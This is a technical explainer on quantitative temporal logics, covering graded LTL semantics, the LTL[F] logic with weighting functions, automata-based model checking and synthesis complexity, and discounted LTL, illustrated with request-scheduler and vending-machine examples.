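# Quantitative temporal logics: specifying goals by degree for control, planning and learning agents

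## Temporal logic and the step from true-or-false to degrees

A temporal logic is a formal language for stating how a system should behave over time, for example that a lift never moves with its doors open or that a server eventually answers every request. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed the best-known one, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 as a tool for checking programs, and engineers still use it mainly to check hardware and software. An LTL formula is either true or false of a given behaviour, whereas a quantitative temporal logic assigns the behaviour a number. This matters most when a controller, planner or learning agent has to choose between two imperfect options, because a formula that is false of both gives no reason to prefer either.

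### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula is true or false of a run, the sequence of states a system passes through at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. A run may be finite or, as with a server that never shuts down, infinite. Each state has atomic propositions, basic facts that hold or fail at that step. The example here uses two, *request* (a client asks for a resource) and *grant* (the scheduler hands the resource over).

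The ordinary connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies" combine facts about one step. Four temporal operators reach along the run:

- X p ("next") holds at a step if p holds at the following step.
- F p ("eventually") holds if p holds now or at some later step.
- G p ("always") holds if p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until") holds if q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that one.

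F p abbreviates "true U p", and G p abbreviates "not F not p". On a finite run, X p is false at the last step because there is no next step. A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

"Every request is eventually granted" becomes G(request → F grant). F grant holds at a step if a grant occurs then or later. The implication therefore fails only at a step where a client makes a request and no grant occurs then or later. The outer G requires the implication to hold at every step of the run.

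### What true and false leave out

A scheduler that grants each request one step later satisfies the formula, and so does one that takes a thousand steps. The formula is also true of a scheduler that grants at every step, whether or not there is a request, and of one that never receives a request. A scheduler that drops only one request gets the same "false" as one that drops a thousand.

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, start from a similar formula in which the response may be a grant or a denial. They argue that quick responses should score differently from slow ones, and grants differently from denials. Henzinger (2013), in *Quantitative reactive modeling and verification*, makes a similar point about incorrect programs, where one may misbehave less often or less badly than another and an engineer has good reason to prefer it.

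A stricter Boolean formula only moves the cutoff between success and failure. Repeated use of X can express "a grant within three steps", but a grant at step four then counts as a failure, just like a grant at step one thousand. Almagor and colleagues observe that any such formula divides the future into finitely many zones, the last of which is an unbounded "far future", and adding more X operators only adds more zones.

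Faella, Legay and Stoelinga (2008), in *Model checking Quantitative Linear Time Logic*, point out a separate problem with models, which is that engineers usually know the values in a system description only approximately, from measurement, learning or educated guesses. A tiny change in one of those values can flip a Boolean verdict, so the verdict may depend on more precision than the values have.

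### From a verdict to a number

A quantitative semantics is a function that takes a formula and a run and returns a number. Ordinary LTL is the special case where the only numbers are 0 and 1. Most quantitative versions on the scale from 0 to 1 begin with the same replacements, working up from the smallest parts of the formula:

- "not p" becomes 1 minus the value of p.
- "p and q" becomes the minimum of the two values, and "p or q" the maximum.
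- "p implies q" becomes the maximum of (1 − p) and q.
- X p takes the value of p at the next step.
- F p becomes the maximum of p over the current and all later steps, and G p the minimum.
- p U q considers each step at which q might come true, takes the minimum of q there and p at all the steps before, and keeps the best result.

Faella and colleagues' logic QLTL works this way, but uses suprema and infima instead of maxima and minima because its runs are infinite. If every atomic proposition is 0 or 1, the result is the ordinary LTL truth value, so the min/max reading adds something only when atomic propositions come in degrees.

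So let *request* measure urgency, and let *grant* measure the share of the requested capacity that the scheduler hands over. Here is a run of four steps:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| request | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| grant | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| F grant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| request → F grant | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each entry in the third row is the largest grant from that step to the end, so the row is quickest to fill from the right. In the fourth row, the value is max(1 − 1, 0.8) = 0.8 at step 0 and max(1 − 0.6, 0.5) = 0.5 at step 2. Steps 1 and 3 have no request, so the implication has value 1 there. The outer G takes the minimum of the fourth row, so the run scores 0.5.

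The 0.5 is the size of the last grant. More generally, Faella and colleagues prove that a QLTL formula always takes a value that some atomic proposition takes on the run, or 1 minus such a value. Min and max return one of their inputs and never combine them, which is why the logic LTL[F] adds functions such as weighted averages.

Raising the first grant from 0.8 to 1 leaves the score at 0.5, because the second request limits it. Deleting the first grant also leaves the score at 0.5, because the grant at step 3 then answers both requests and the formula doesn't require one grant per request. Delaying the last grant by a thousand steps would change nothing either, since F takes the best future value however distant it is. The min/max reading therefore grades the size of a grant but, like the true-or-false reading, doesn't measure delay.

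Taking the minimum over time also lets a single failure determine the value. *Fuzzy Time in LTL* (Frigeri, Pasquale and Spoletini, 2012) gives the example of the statement "this week no power outage happened". Under a minimum, one outage is enough to lower this statement's value, however uneventful the rest of the week is.

*Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) compares the min/max reading of the connectives on finite runs with two alternatives. In the product reading, "and" multiplies the values and "or" gives a + b − ab, as with the probabilities of independent events. In the Łukasiewicz reading, "and" gives a + b − 1 (or 0 if that is negative) and "or" gives a + b, capped at 1. On the original four-step run, the product reading gives 0.63 and the Łukasiewicz reading 0.9, against 0.5 for min/max. The score of a formula on a given run therefore depends on the reading chosen,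 which the formula does not show.

Neither the product nor the Łukasiewicz reading distinguishes one complete failure from many. In both, as in min/max, "and" returns 0 whenever any input is 0, so completely ignoring one urgent request scores the same as completely ignoring a thousand. These two readings also lower the score as imperfect steps accumulate. If the implication has value 0.99 at each of a thousand steps, min/max gives 0.99, the product gives about 0.00004, and the Łukasiewicz value reaches 0 after a hundred steps.

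Min/max also has the advantage of preserving the algebra of LTL. Andreoni and colleagues show that only min/max, where "and" and "or" distribute over each other, keeps all the usual equivalences between temporal operators. Under the other two readings, some operators that LTL treats as abbreviations need separate definitions. Min/max may still not be the best choice for every purpose. When the same researchers trained networks to recognise images, with only a label for whether each whole sequence obeyed a temporal rule, the choice of reading significantly affected accuracy.

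### What the number means

Suppose someone reports that a scheduler scores 0.9. That could mean at least three different things.

A value of 0.9 could describe the quality of satisfaction. In that case, the designer has ranked the acceptable behaviours, perhaps putting a full grant above a partial one, and 0.9 is a position in that ranking. The designer also chose the scale, so the number reflects only the designer's choices.

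The degree of satisfaction could be a margin before violation. If a room must stay below 25 degrees and peaks at 24.1, the margin is 0.9 degrees; if it peaks at 26, the margin is −1. In signal temporal logic, this margin is called robustness. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) states the convention that strictly positive robustness implies satisfaction and strictly negative robustness implies violation, while at exactly zero one has to check the Boolean definition. A larger margin is safer against disturbance but need not be better. A room at 5 degrees has a margin of 20 but is uncomfortably cold.

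The number could also be a probability. Suppose the scheduler runs on unreliable hardware, and nine runs in ten satisfy G(request → F grant). The probability measures how likely a run is to satisfy the formula, but the formula is still either true or false on each run, so a grant after a thousand steps counts as a complete success here too. Henzinger similarly observes that verification methods for probabilistic systems have mostly stayed Boolean at their core.

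Frigeri and colleagues distinguish a probability from a degree of truth by whether the number becomes 0 or 1 once the outcome is known. "Tomorrow there will be a power outage" may have a probability of 3.8%, which becomes 0 or 1 by tomorrow night. "Tomorrow the number of power outages will be low" may have a truth degree of 0.038, meaning that there will be many. Counting the outages does not turn this degree into 0 or 1, because the word "low" is vague.

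A single value can also combine degree of satisfaction with probability. For systems with random transitions, Faella and colleagues define the value of a formula as its expected value over runs. An expected value of 0.9 may mean that every run scores 0.9, or that nine runs in ten score 1 and the rest score 0.

### Checking, building and deciding

*Model checking* takes a finite model of a system, made up of states and the possible moves between them, and evaluates the formula over all runs. In the Boolean case, the answer is yes, or no with a counterexample. In the quantitative version of Almagor and colleagues, the answer is the lowest value the formula takes on any run, and a run with that value takes the place of the counterexample.

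*Synthesis* constructs the system from the formula. The environment controls the inputs (here, the requests) and the controller sets the outputs (the grants). The goal is a controller whose worst run, over all possible input sequences, scores as high as possible.

A *threshold problem* is a yes-or-no question about a formula's value, such as whether it is at least 0.7. If a formula has only finitely many possible values, asking the question for each of them finds the exact value. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) treats a reduction of this sort, from one multi-valued problem to a linear number of classical ones, as standard for multi-valued logics. This method no longer works when there are infinitely many possible values, and even changing "at least 0.7" to "more than 0.7" can then require a different method.

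Much of this relies on *Büchi automata*. An ordinary finite automaton accepts a word if it ends in an accepting state, but an infinite run has no end, so a Büchi automaton accepts if it visits accepting states infinitely often. To check a system, one translates the formula into such an automaton, combines it with the system model and searches for accepted runs.

In the automaton of Faella and colleagues, each state assigns a value to every part of the formula. One of their examples shows why the "infinitely often" condition is necessary. Suppose p is always 0.7 and q is always 0.3. The value of p U q is then 0.3, since q never exceeds 0.3. At each step, the value must equal the maximum of q now and min(p now, the value of p U q at the next step). A constant 0.6 also passes this check, since max(0.3, min(0.7, 0.6)) = 0.6, because the check lets every step defer q to the next one. Requiring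 the value of p U q to equal the value of q infinitely often excludes the incorrect 0.6.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models choices with random outcomes. In each state an agent picks an action, and the action determines the probabilities of the next states. For a fixed rule for picking actions, one can calculate the probability that a run satisfies a formula, or the expected satisfaction value. One can then look for the rule that maximizes either quantity.

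### Earlier logics with more than two values

Temporal logics first moved beyond true and false to describe systems whose facts did not fit either value. In multi-valued temporal logics, an atomic proposition may take values such as "unknown" or "don't care", which helps when a model leaves out detail or combines inconsistent descriptions. The values need not be numbers. *Weighted Linear Dynamic Logic* (Droste and Rahonis, 2016) traces the weighted versions of LTL back to a version that takes its values from De Morgan algebras, which are abstract structures with their own "and", "or" and "not".

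Fuzzy temporal logics give formulas truth values from 0 to 1. Lamine and Kabanza kept the syntax of LTL but interpreted its Boolean connectives as min, max and 1 − x. Thiele and Kalenka added operators for short and long distances in time, and Moon and colleagues gave degrees to events and states. Frigeri and colleagues argued that existing fuzzy languages could not express "soon" or "almost always", and proposed operators for such phrases.

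De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) took another approach to time in *Discounting the future in systems theory*. They borrowed discounting from economics, where, for some factor *a* between 0 and 1, a payoff of 1 is worth 1 today, *a* tomorrow and *a*² the day after. They argued that in engineering, too, a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. Discounting also has two mathematical benefits. Small changes to a system cause only small changes in the values, and an algorithm can compute the values to any desired precision.

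*Model checking discounted temporal properties* (De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2004) added discounting to a branching-time logic, whose formulas can refer to all the possible futures of a state or to just one of them. As described in an earlier technical report with the same title (2003), the logic uses min and max for the connectives, discounts every operator along a path, and adds a new operator that averages values along a path. The 2005 journal version defines the logic's values in two ways, by paths and by fixpoints (values that stay the same when one reapplies their defining equation). The two definitions agree only without discounting, so a designer who uses discounting has to say which one is meant.

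In most of this work, the degrees came from the system, because its signals were fuzzy, its moves were random or its description was incomplete. Almagor and colleagues put the degrees in the specification instead, so a scheduler can receive a score between 0 and 1 even when every request and grant is either true or false.

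## Scoring a request scheduler with LTL[F]

LTL[F] is LTL plus a set F of functions on the numbers from 0 to 1, which the designer uses to weight the parts of a formula. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2013), in *Formalizing and reasoning about quality*, introduced the logic, and their journal article of 2016 works it out in full. Atomic propositions stay Boolean in the basic version, so all the values between 0 and 1 come from the functions. (The F in the name has nothing to do with the operator F, "eventually".)

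### The logic

The smallest formulas are True, False and the atomic propositions. Larger ones come from applying X, U or a function in F to smaller ones. The table gives the satisfaction value of each kind of formula on a run.

| Formula | Satisfaction value |
|---|---|
| True | 1 |
| False | 0 |
| atomic proposition p | 1 if p holds at step 0, otherwise 0 |
| f(φ₁, …, φₖ), with f in F | f applied to the values of φ₁, …, φₖ |
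| X φ | the value of φ on the run that starts at step 1 |
| φ₁ U φ₂ | the maximum over all steps i of: min(φ₂ from step i, φ₁ from each of the steps 0 to i − 1) |

Apart from the row for functions, this is the min/max reading of LTL.

F may contain any functions on [0,1], with any number of inputs. It usually contains the ordinary connectives in their min/max reading, and if it contains nothing else, the logic is plain LTL. Two further functions do much of the work in the examples, each with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

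- scaling: ▽λ x = λ·x
- weighted average: x ⊕λ y = λ·x + (1 − λ)·y

Suppose two servers send messages, and server 1 sends twice as many as server 2. If φ₁ and φ₂ score the servers separately, then φ₁ ⊕2/3 φ₂ scores the pair, with two thirds of the weight on server 1. The designer chooses the functions, although Almagor and colleagues have also generated scaling factors from scored example runs.

### Grants that come at once and last two steps

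Suppose a client needs the resource immediately and for two steps in a row. The formula is

G(request → (grant ⊕3/4 X grant)).

At a step without a request, the implication has value 1. At a step with a request, its value is 3/4 times *grant* now plus 1/4 times *grant* at the next step:

| Grant at the step of the request | Grant at the next step | Value |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 3/4 |
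| no | yes | 1/4 |
| no | no | 0 |

The G then takes the minimum over the run. Suppose there are requests at steps 0 and 3, and grants at steps 0, 1 and 3. The first request scores 1 and the second 3/4, so the run scores 3/4. Moving the last grant from step 3 to step 4 would lower the score to 1/4, and moving it to step 5 would lower it to 0. A late grant gets partial credit only if it is one step late.

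On a finite run, X grant has value 0 at the last step, so a request there scores at most 3/4, however quickly the scheduler reacts.

A score of this kind translates exactly into ordinary LTL. The run scores at least 1/4 if and only if it satisfies G(request → (grant ∨ X grant)), at least 3/4 if and only if it satisfies G(request → grant), and 1 if and only if it satisfies G(request → (grant ∧ X grant)). The score therefore shows how many of these three increasingly strict formulas the run satisfies. The exact weight hardly matters here, because replacing 3/4 with 0.6 or 0.9 would leave the same formulas in the same order, and the same schedulers would come out best. The weight matters when another function combines this score with a different one, as in the example of the two servers.

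Almagor and colleagues prove that such a translation always exists. For every LTL[F] formula φ and every set P of values, some LTL formula is true of exactly those runs on which the value of φ lies in P. That formula may be exponentially longer than φ, and they show that its length must sometimes grow faster than any polynomial in the length of φ. LTL can therefore express any division of runs that LTL[F] makes with a single cutoff. The advantage of LTL[F] is that one short formula can replace many long ones and also rank the runs.

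Like G(request → F grant), the formula never counts a grant against the scheduler, so one that grants at every step always scores 1.

### When nothing is requested

A run without requests also scores 1, since no request goes unanswered. Engineers call such a success vacuous and usually look for it after verification by changing the formula. For example, they might replace F grant with False in G(request → F grant) and check the system again. If the system still passes, it never had any requests.

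In LTL[F], the designer can put the test into the score. Almagor and colleagues give the formula

G(request → F(grant ⊕1/2 X grant)) ∧ ¬(▽3/4 G ¬request).

The left part grades the grants and the right part penalises silence. Here is how three runs come out:

- Some client makes a request, and every request eventually gets a grant that lasts two steps. The left part is 1. G ¬request is 0, scaling leaves it at 0, and "not" turns it into 1. The run scores min(1, 1) = 1.
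- The same, but no grant lasts longer than one step. The average is now at most 1/2, so the left part is 1/2 and the run scores 1/2.
- No client ever makes a request. The left part is 1, but G ¬request is also 1, which scaling turns into 3/4 and "not" into 1/4. The run scores 1/4.

A run with a request that never gets any grant scores 0, so this designer considers an ignored client worse than having no clients.

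F takes the best future value, so a single two-step grant counts in full for every earlier request. On an infinite run, a scheduler can therefore score 1 instead of 1/2 while answering almost all requests with one-step grants, as long as two-step grants keep occurring, however rarely.

A single request also removes the whole penalty for silence. A different formula from the same article, G((▽1/3 ¬request) ∨ F grant), is stricter. It gives 1/3 to a run that satisfies the Boolean version only because the requests stop at some point, even if the run had a thousand requests and all of them were answered. The scheduler could raise that run's score to 1 by continuing to issue grants after the requests stop.

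### Ceilings and floors

Scaling lowers the best value that a formula can reach, so ▽3/4 φ never exceeds 3/4. Sometimes a designer needs the reverse, a limit on how much damage the failure of φ can do. Almagor and colleagues call the operator for this *necessity*:

▼λ x = λ·x + (1 − λ).

If φ has value 1, so does ▼λ φ. If φ has value 0, ▼λ φ has value 1 − λ, the lowest it can take. Here 1 means "no problems" and 0 means "critical problems", and ▼λ multiplies the size of the problem by λ. The closer λ is to 1, the more necessary φ becomes.

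Their example is a vending machine that sells coffee and tea. It must always have something to sell, and it would be nice if it always had both:

G((coffee ∨ tea) ∧ ▼3/4 (coffee ∧ tea)).

With both drinks in stock, a step scores min(1, 1) = 1. With only one, it scores min(1, 1/4) = 1/4. With neither, it scores min(0, 1/4) = 0. If the designer had used scaling instead of necessity, a machine with both drinks would score 3/4, and a machine without tea would score 0, the same as one with neither drink.

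The machine should also have coins for change, but this matters much less, so the formula for it is ▼1/8 G coins, which never falls below 7/8. Joining the two formulas with "and" gives the smaller of their values. A machine that always has both drinks but sometimes lacks coins therefore scores 7/8, and one that once runs out of tea scores 1/4 whether or not it ever lacks coins. A designer who wants every fault to lower the score needs a weighted average instead.

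Necessity and scaling are duals, since ▼λ φ is the same as ¬▽λ ¬φ. The penalty for silence in the scheduler's formula can therefore be written as the necessity formula ▼3/4 F request, where F request means that a request eventually comes. The value of this formula is never below 1/4.

A third operator, *confidence*, pulls values towards 1/2 from both sides. Writing it as C, the definition is Cλ x = λ·x + (1 − λ)/2. Almagor and colleagues use it for a scheduler that should answer requests without wasting grants:

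G(request → ((grant ∧ ¬X grant) ∨ C3/4 (¬grant ∧ X grant) ∨ C1/2 (grant ∧ X grant))).

When a request arrives, the score for that step is 1 if the scheduler grants only at that step, 7/8 if it grants only at the next step, 3/4 if it grants at both, and 1/4 if it grants at neither. Granting at both steps, which was best under the first formula, now scores lower than granting only at the next step. The scheduler that grants at every step drops from 1 to 3/4.

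If F contains only the ordinary connectives, scaling, necessity and confidence, the translation into LTL stays short for questions of the form "is the value at least c?". The value of ▽λ φ reaches c exactly when the value of φ reaches c/λ, which is impossible if c/λ is above 1. For the vending machine, "at least 1/2" translates to G(coffee ∧ tea), and "at least 1/4" translates to G(coffee ∨ tea) because the necessity part always reaches 1/4 by itself.

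### Why a formula has only finitely many values

Almagor and colleagues show that a formula φ has at most 2^|φ| possible values, where |φ| is the number of nodes in its syntax tree. This bound holds even when the formula uses averages, however long the run. The formula grant ⊕3/4 X grant has four nodes (the average, the X and two occurrences of *grant*), so the bound is 16, and the actual number of values is four.

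The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. An atomic proposition has two possible values. X φ has the same possible values as φ, because it is φ evaluated one step later. An until formula combines its two subformulas with min and max, which always return one of their inputs, so it has at most as many values as the two subformulas have in total. A function f can return a different value for each combination of inputs, so its maximum number of values is the product of the numbers for its inputs. If φ₁ has size a and at most 2^a values, and φ₂ has size b and at most 2^b values, then f(φ₁, φ₂) has at most 2^(a+b) values. Its size is a + b + 1, so it stays within the bound of 2^(a+b+1).

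The argument works because each function in the formula applies once to the values of its parts, however long the run is, and the temporal operators only select among the results. An operator that averaged over time would break the argument, since every extra step could create a new value. Almagor and colleagues note that when other researchers added averaging over time to LTL, both satisfiability and model checking became undecidable, so no algorithm can solve them in every case. Combining even the ordinary ⊕ with discounting also makes model checking undecidable. The minimum in G is harsh, but it helps keep these problems decidable.

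The exponential bound is also the best possible. Take the average with λ = 1/2 and nest it:

p₁ ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ (p₃ ⊕ … pₙ)).

The value is p₁/2 + p₂/4 + p₃/8 and so on, with the last two propositions sharing the same weight. When the last proposition is false, the others are the binary digits of the value, so each choice of the first n − 1 propositions gives a different value. With 21 propositions, the formula has 41 nodes and can take more than a million values.

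An algorithm can generate the possible values one at a time instead of storing them all. It goes through the syntax tree, chooses 0 or 1 for each atomic proposition, chooses which side of each until formula supplies its value, and calculates the result. Then it erases the result and tries the next combination. This produces every possible value, along with some impossible ones, because the same proposition may appear twice in the tree and get different choices. The later tests eliminate the impossible values.

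### An automaton whose states hold values

An ordinary Büchi automaton is enough because each formula can take only finitely many values. Given a formula φ and a set P of values, Almagor and colleagues build an automaton that accepts a run exactly when the value of φ on that run lies in P. To check whether the value is at least 1/2, we set P to the interval from 1/2 to 1.

A state of the automaton assigns a value to every subformula of φ. The automaton of Faella and colleagues did the same, but took its values from the atomic propositions of the system. Here they come from the functions in the formula. Take F(grant ⊕1/2 X grant) and a run with one grant, at step 1:

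| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X grant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| grant ⊕1/2 X grant | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| F(grant ⊕1/2 X grant) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Each column is one state. Four conditions make sure that the automaton accepts only if the columns are right:

- *Consistency.* Within a column, atomic propositions have value 0 or 1, and the value of f(φ₁, …, φₖ) is f applied to the values of its parts. This ties the third row to the two above it.
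- *Start.* In the first column, the value of the whole formula must lie in P.
- *Transitions.* The atomic propositions in a column must match what happens in the run at that step. X φ must equal the value of φ in the next column. The value of φ₁ U φ₂ must equal max(φ₂, min(φ₁, the value of φ₁ U φ₂ in the next column)). For F, where φ₁ is True, this is simply the larger of the value now and the F value in the next column.
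- *Acceptance.* For each until formula φ₁ U φ₂, its value must equal the value of φ₂ in infinitely many columns.

At step 0, the automaton has to choose a value for X grant before reading step 1. It is nondeterministic, so it can choose either value, but a wrong choice leads to a state with no legal move.

The acceptance condition excludes wrong values that never reach such a dead end, as in the automaton of Faella and colleagues. For example, a bottom row of 1s satisfies every transition but never matches the third row.

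These conditions determine the correct value of an until formula. Unrolling the transition rule forwards shows that the value in a column is at least as large as what any later step gives, so it can't be too low. It also can't be too high, because the acceptance condition guarantees a later column where φ₁ U φ₂ and φ₂ agree, and the value there is one that a step actually gives. Going back from that column, the rule can only produce values that some step gives.

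If φ has size n, it has at most n subformulas, which together have at most 2^n different values. Each state assigns one value to each subformula, so there are at most (2^n)^n = 2^(n²) states. The usual construction for LTL assigns true or false to each subformula, which gives about 2^n states. The increase in the exponent from n to n² is manageable because one state can be written in polynomially many bits.

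### What it costs to compute

In LTL[F], satisfiability means finding the highest value that φ takes on any run. Because φ has only finitely many values, satisfiability and model checking both reduce to threshold problems. To find the highest value, the algorithm checks, for each candidate value v, whether the automaton for P = [v, 1] accepts any run. For model checking, it combines the system with the automaton for values below v. If the combination accepts a run, the system's value is below v.

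There may be exponentially many thresholds and states, but the algorithm holds only one threshold and a few states in memory at a time, building new states as it goes. Both problems are therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Boolean LTL has the same bound. A single recorded run can be scored in polynomial time by working up from the smallest subformulas.

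The logic can also measure how far apart two specifications are. The largest value of φ₁ − φ₂ over all runs equals 2·max(φ₁ ⊕1/2 ¬φ₂) − 1, where ⊕1/2 averages two values, so the comparison becomes a satisfiability problem. For example, the formula for two-step grants differs by at most 1/2 from G(request → (grant ∨ ▽3/4 X grant)), which gives 1 for an immediate grant and 3/4 for one a step late. The difference reaches 1/2 when a scheduler grants each request one step late and for only one step, which scores 1/4 under the first formula and 3/4 under the second.

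Synthesis is harder. For each threshold v, the algorithm looks for a scheduler that makes every run score at least v, whatever the sequence of requests. This problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula and that no other problem in the class is essentially harder. Repeating the search for exponentially many thresholds does not change the class.

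LTL synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so the functions add little theoretical complexity, but LTL synthesis already takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. For specifications that pair an assumption about the environment with a guarantee by the system, *Quantitative Assume Guarantee Synthesis* (Almagor, Kupferman and colleagues, 2018) points to GR(1), a restricted fragment of LTL for which synthesis is efficient.

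All these results assume that the functions in F are no harder to compute than the problem itself, which means they are in PSPACE for satisfiability and model checking and in 2EXPTIME for synthesis. A function symbol counts as one node however complicated the function is. If F contains a slow simulation of the heat in a server room, the simulation becomes the bottleneck.

The method also extends to systems whose atomic propositions have degrees. Model checking works as before, because a finite system contains only finitely many values. The 2016 article left open the problem of finding the best possible run or system in that setting.

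### Judging a system by its worst run

Valuing a system by its worst run generalises the Boolean convention, in which a system satisfies a formula if all its runs do. With graded formulas, though, this can have strange effects. For example, the possible request sequences include one with no requests, and every scheduler scores 1/4 on it under the formula that penalises silence. So no scheduler can have a value above 1/4, and one that always holds its grants for two steps ties with one that never does, which means synthesis may return either. The penalty makes sense in model checking, where the requests come from the model and a low score alerts the engineer to a run without any, but the designer should leave it out for synthesis.

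More generally, a designer can exclude unhelpful inputs by writing the specification as an implication, "if the environment behaves like this, then …". An implication has value 1 whenever its left side has value 0, so the excluded runs no longer lower the score. This is safe only if the controller can't make the left side false itself. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) gives an example where it can. A robot vacuum cleaner has to clean two rooms but must not vacuum a room while the cat is in it, and the designer assumes that the cat eventually leaves each room. The controller decides when the run ends. If it ends the run at the first step, the cat has had no time to leave, so the assumption is false and the specification is true without any cleaning. The paper proposes evaluating the assumption on the infinite run and only the robot's task on the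 finite part.

A scheduler that doesn't know the future may be able to guarantee only a low value, even for a sensible specification. Almagor and Kupferman (2016), in *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*, take the formula for two-step grants with weights 2/3 and 1/3 and add the condition that if the requests eventually stop for good, the scheduler must never have granted at two successive steps. If it has, the requests may stop and the condition fails. To guarantee a value above 0, the scheduler must therefore avoid successive grants, which limits the grade for its grants to 2/3. The limit falls to 1/3 if clients can make requests at two successive steps, because only one of the two requests can get an immediate grant. But if each step has a fixed positive chance of a request, the requests stop forever with probability 0, so a scheduler that grants each request at once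 and for two steps has an expected value of 1.

Scoring schedulers by their worst run can also hide large differences between them. The earlier formula against wasted grants gives a score of 1 when the only grant comes at the step of the request, and 7/8 when it comes at the next step. No scheduler can guarantee 1, because requests at two successive steps would both need an immediate grant, and the second grant would lower the first request's score. The best score a scheduler can guarantee is therefore 7/8. A scheduler that ignores the requests and grants at every other step is optimal by this standard, since each request gets its one grant either at once or a step later.

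Suppose, as in the model of Almagor and Kupferman, that the scheduler sees a request before deciding on that step's grant. It could then grant each request at once unless it granted at the previous step, in which case it grants one step later. This scheduler scores 1 on every run without successive requests and never scores less than the one that ignores its clients, but its value is still 7/8.

*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) addresses ties of this kind for finite runs. It gives a controller several weighted Boolean goals, scores each run by the total weight of the goals it achieves, and values the controller by its worst run. (Dividing a run's score by the total weight of all the goals gives a function that F could contain.) In the paper's example, a robot should visit as many of five rooms as possible. One path leads to Room 1 for certain. On the other, a switch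 outside the robot's control sends it either towards Rooms 2 and 3 or towards Rooms 4 and 5, so it is sure to visit two rooms, but no particular room is guaranteed. Once in Room 2, the robot may be able to go on to Rooms 4 and 5 instead of Room 3, for a total of three. This extra room doesn't raise the controller's value as judged from the start, because runs in which the switch goes the other way still end with two.

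The solution is to maximise the guaranteed value again after every history, which makes the robot take the third room. In experiments, this incremental version took about as long as the plain one and was sometimes faster. The plain version is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis on finite runs.

This works for the robot because the history has ruled out the bad runs, but it would not separate the two schedulers. Successive requests remain possible after every history, so the guarantee from that point on is 7/8 for both. Expected values would not separate them either. If requests arrive at random, independently and with the same probability at each step, then with probability 1 both successive requests and a request at an "off" step eventually occur, and each scheduler scores 7/8. The schedulers score the same here because G takes a minimum over time before any minimum is taken over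 runs.

In other cases, it does lie in the minimum over runs. Almagor and Kupferman describe a controller that replaces a battery during a journey of k steps, but can do so only at stations, which appear at random. Replacing the battery at step t scores t/k, because an early replacement wastes charge. Passing stations without ever replacing it scores 0. The controller can guarantee a positive score only by using the first station, which guarantees 1/k.

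With 100 steps and a station at each step with probability 1/2, this careful controller guarantees a score of 0.01 and averages about 0.02. A controller that waits until step 50 and then takes the next station averages about 0.51, but its worst-run value is 0, because there is a chance of less than one in a quadrillion that the second half of the journey has no station. For cases like this, Almagor and Kupferman show how to synthesise the controller with the highest expected value instead. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness* (Bouyer, Kupferman and colleagues, 2021) adds the functions of LTL[F] to a logic about the strategies of several agents.

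## Making the score fall with delay: discounted LTL

In LTL[F], the value of F grant is the same whether the grant comes after one step or after a thousand. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) adds "until" operators whose value falls with every step of waiting. The resulting logic is discounted LTL, or LTLdisc[D], where D is the set of functions that determine how fast the value falls.

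### Discounting functions and the discounted until

A discounting function η assigns each number of steps i a weight η(i) between 0 and 1. The weights must strictly decrease and tend to 0. Two examples are the exponential function η(i) = 0.9^i and η(i) = 1/(i + 1). The weight never reaches 0, because the next weight would then have to be negative. A hard deadline at step ten gives weight 1 up to that step and 0 afterwards, so it is not a discounting function, although plain LTL can express it.

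Discounted LTL keeps all the operators of LTL in their min/max reading and adds an operator Uη for each η in D. The value of φ₁ Uη φ₂ is the supremum, over all steps i, of the smallest of these numbers:

- η(i) times the value of φ₂ from step i
- η(j) times the value of φ₁ from step j, for each j before i

Without the weights, this is the ordinary until. Discounted "eventually" and "always" are abbreviations, as in LTL: Fη p is True Uη p, and Gη p is ¬Fη ¬p. Their values are simpler:

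| Formula | Value | Value if p is an atomic proposition |
|---|---|---|
| Fη p | supremum of η(i) · (p from step i) | η(i) for the first step i with p, or 0 if there is none |
| Gη p | infimum of 1 − η(i) · (1 − p from step i) | 1 − η(i) for the first step i without p, or 1 if there is none |

With η(i) = 0.9^i, a grant after five steps gives Fη grant the value 0.9^5, or about 0.59. Here are some other delays, with the value of Gη p for a system in which p first fails after the same number of steps:

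| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fη grant | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Gη p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The score of Gη p depends only on when p first fails. A system that first fails at step 44 and never recovers scores 0.99, the same as one that fails at step 44 and recovers immediately. Plain G is still available for properties that must always hold. Almagor and colleagues contrast their logic with an earlier discounted LTL by Mandrali, which discounts every temporal operator and so can't express an ordinary "eventually". Mandrali's logic also adds up the discounted values along a run, whereas Uη takes only the best one.

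### Scoring the scheduler by its longest wait

The scheduler's formula becomes

G(request → Fη grant).

With the same η, a request that waits d steps scores 0.9^d, and G takes the lowest score. If one request waits two steps and another waits five, the run scores about 0.59. If a request is never granted, the run scores 0.

The score can also be 0 even when every request gets a grant. Suppose the first request waits one step, the second two steps, the third three, and so on. The LTL formula G(request → F grant) is true of this run, but the scores of the requests approach 0, so their infimum is 0. A positive score therefore guarantees that the waits in the run are bounded.

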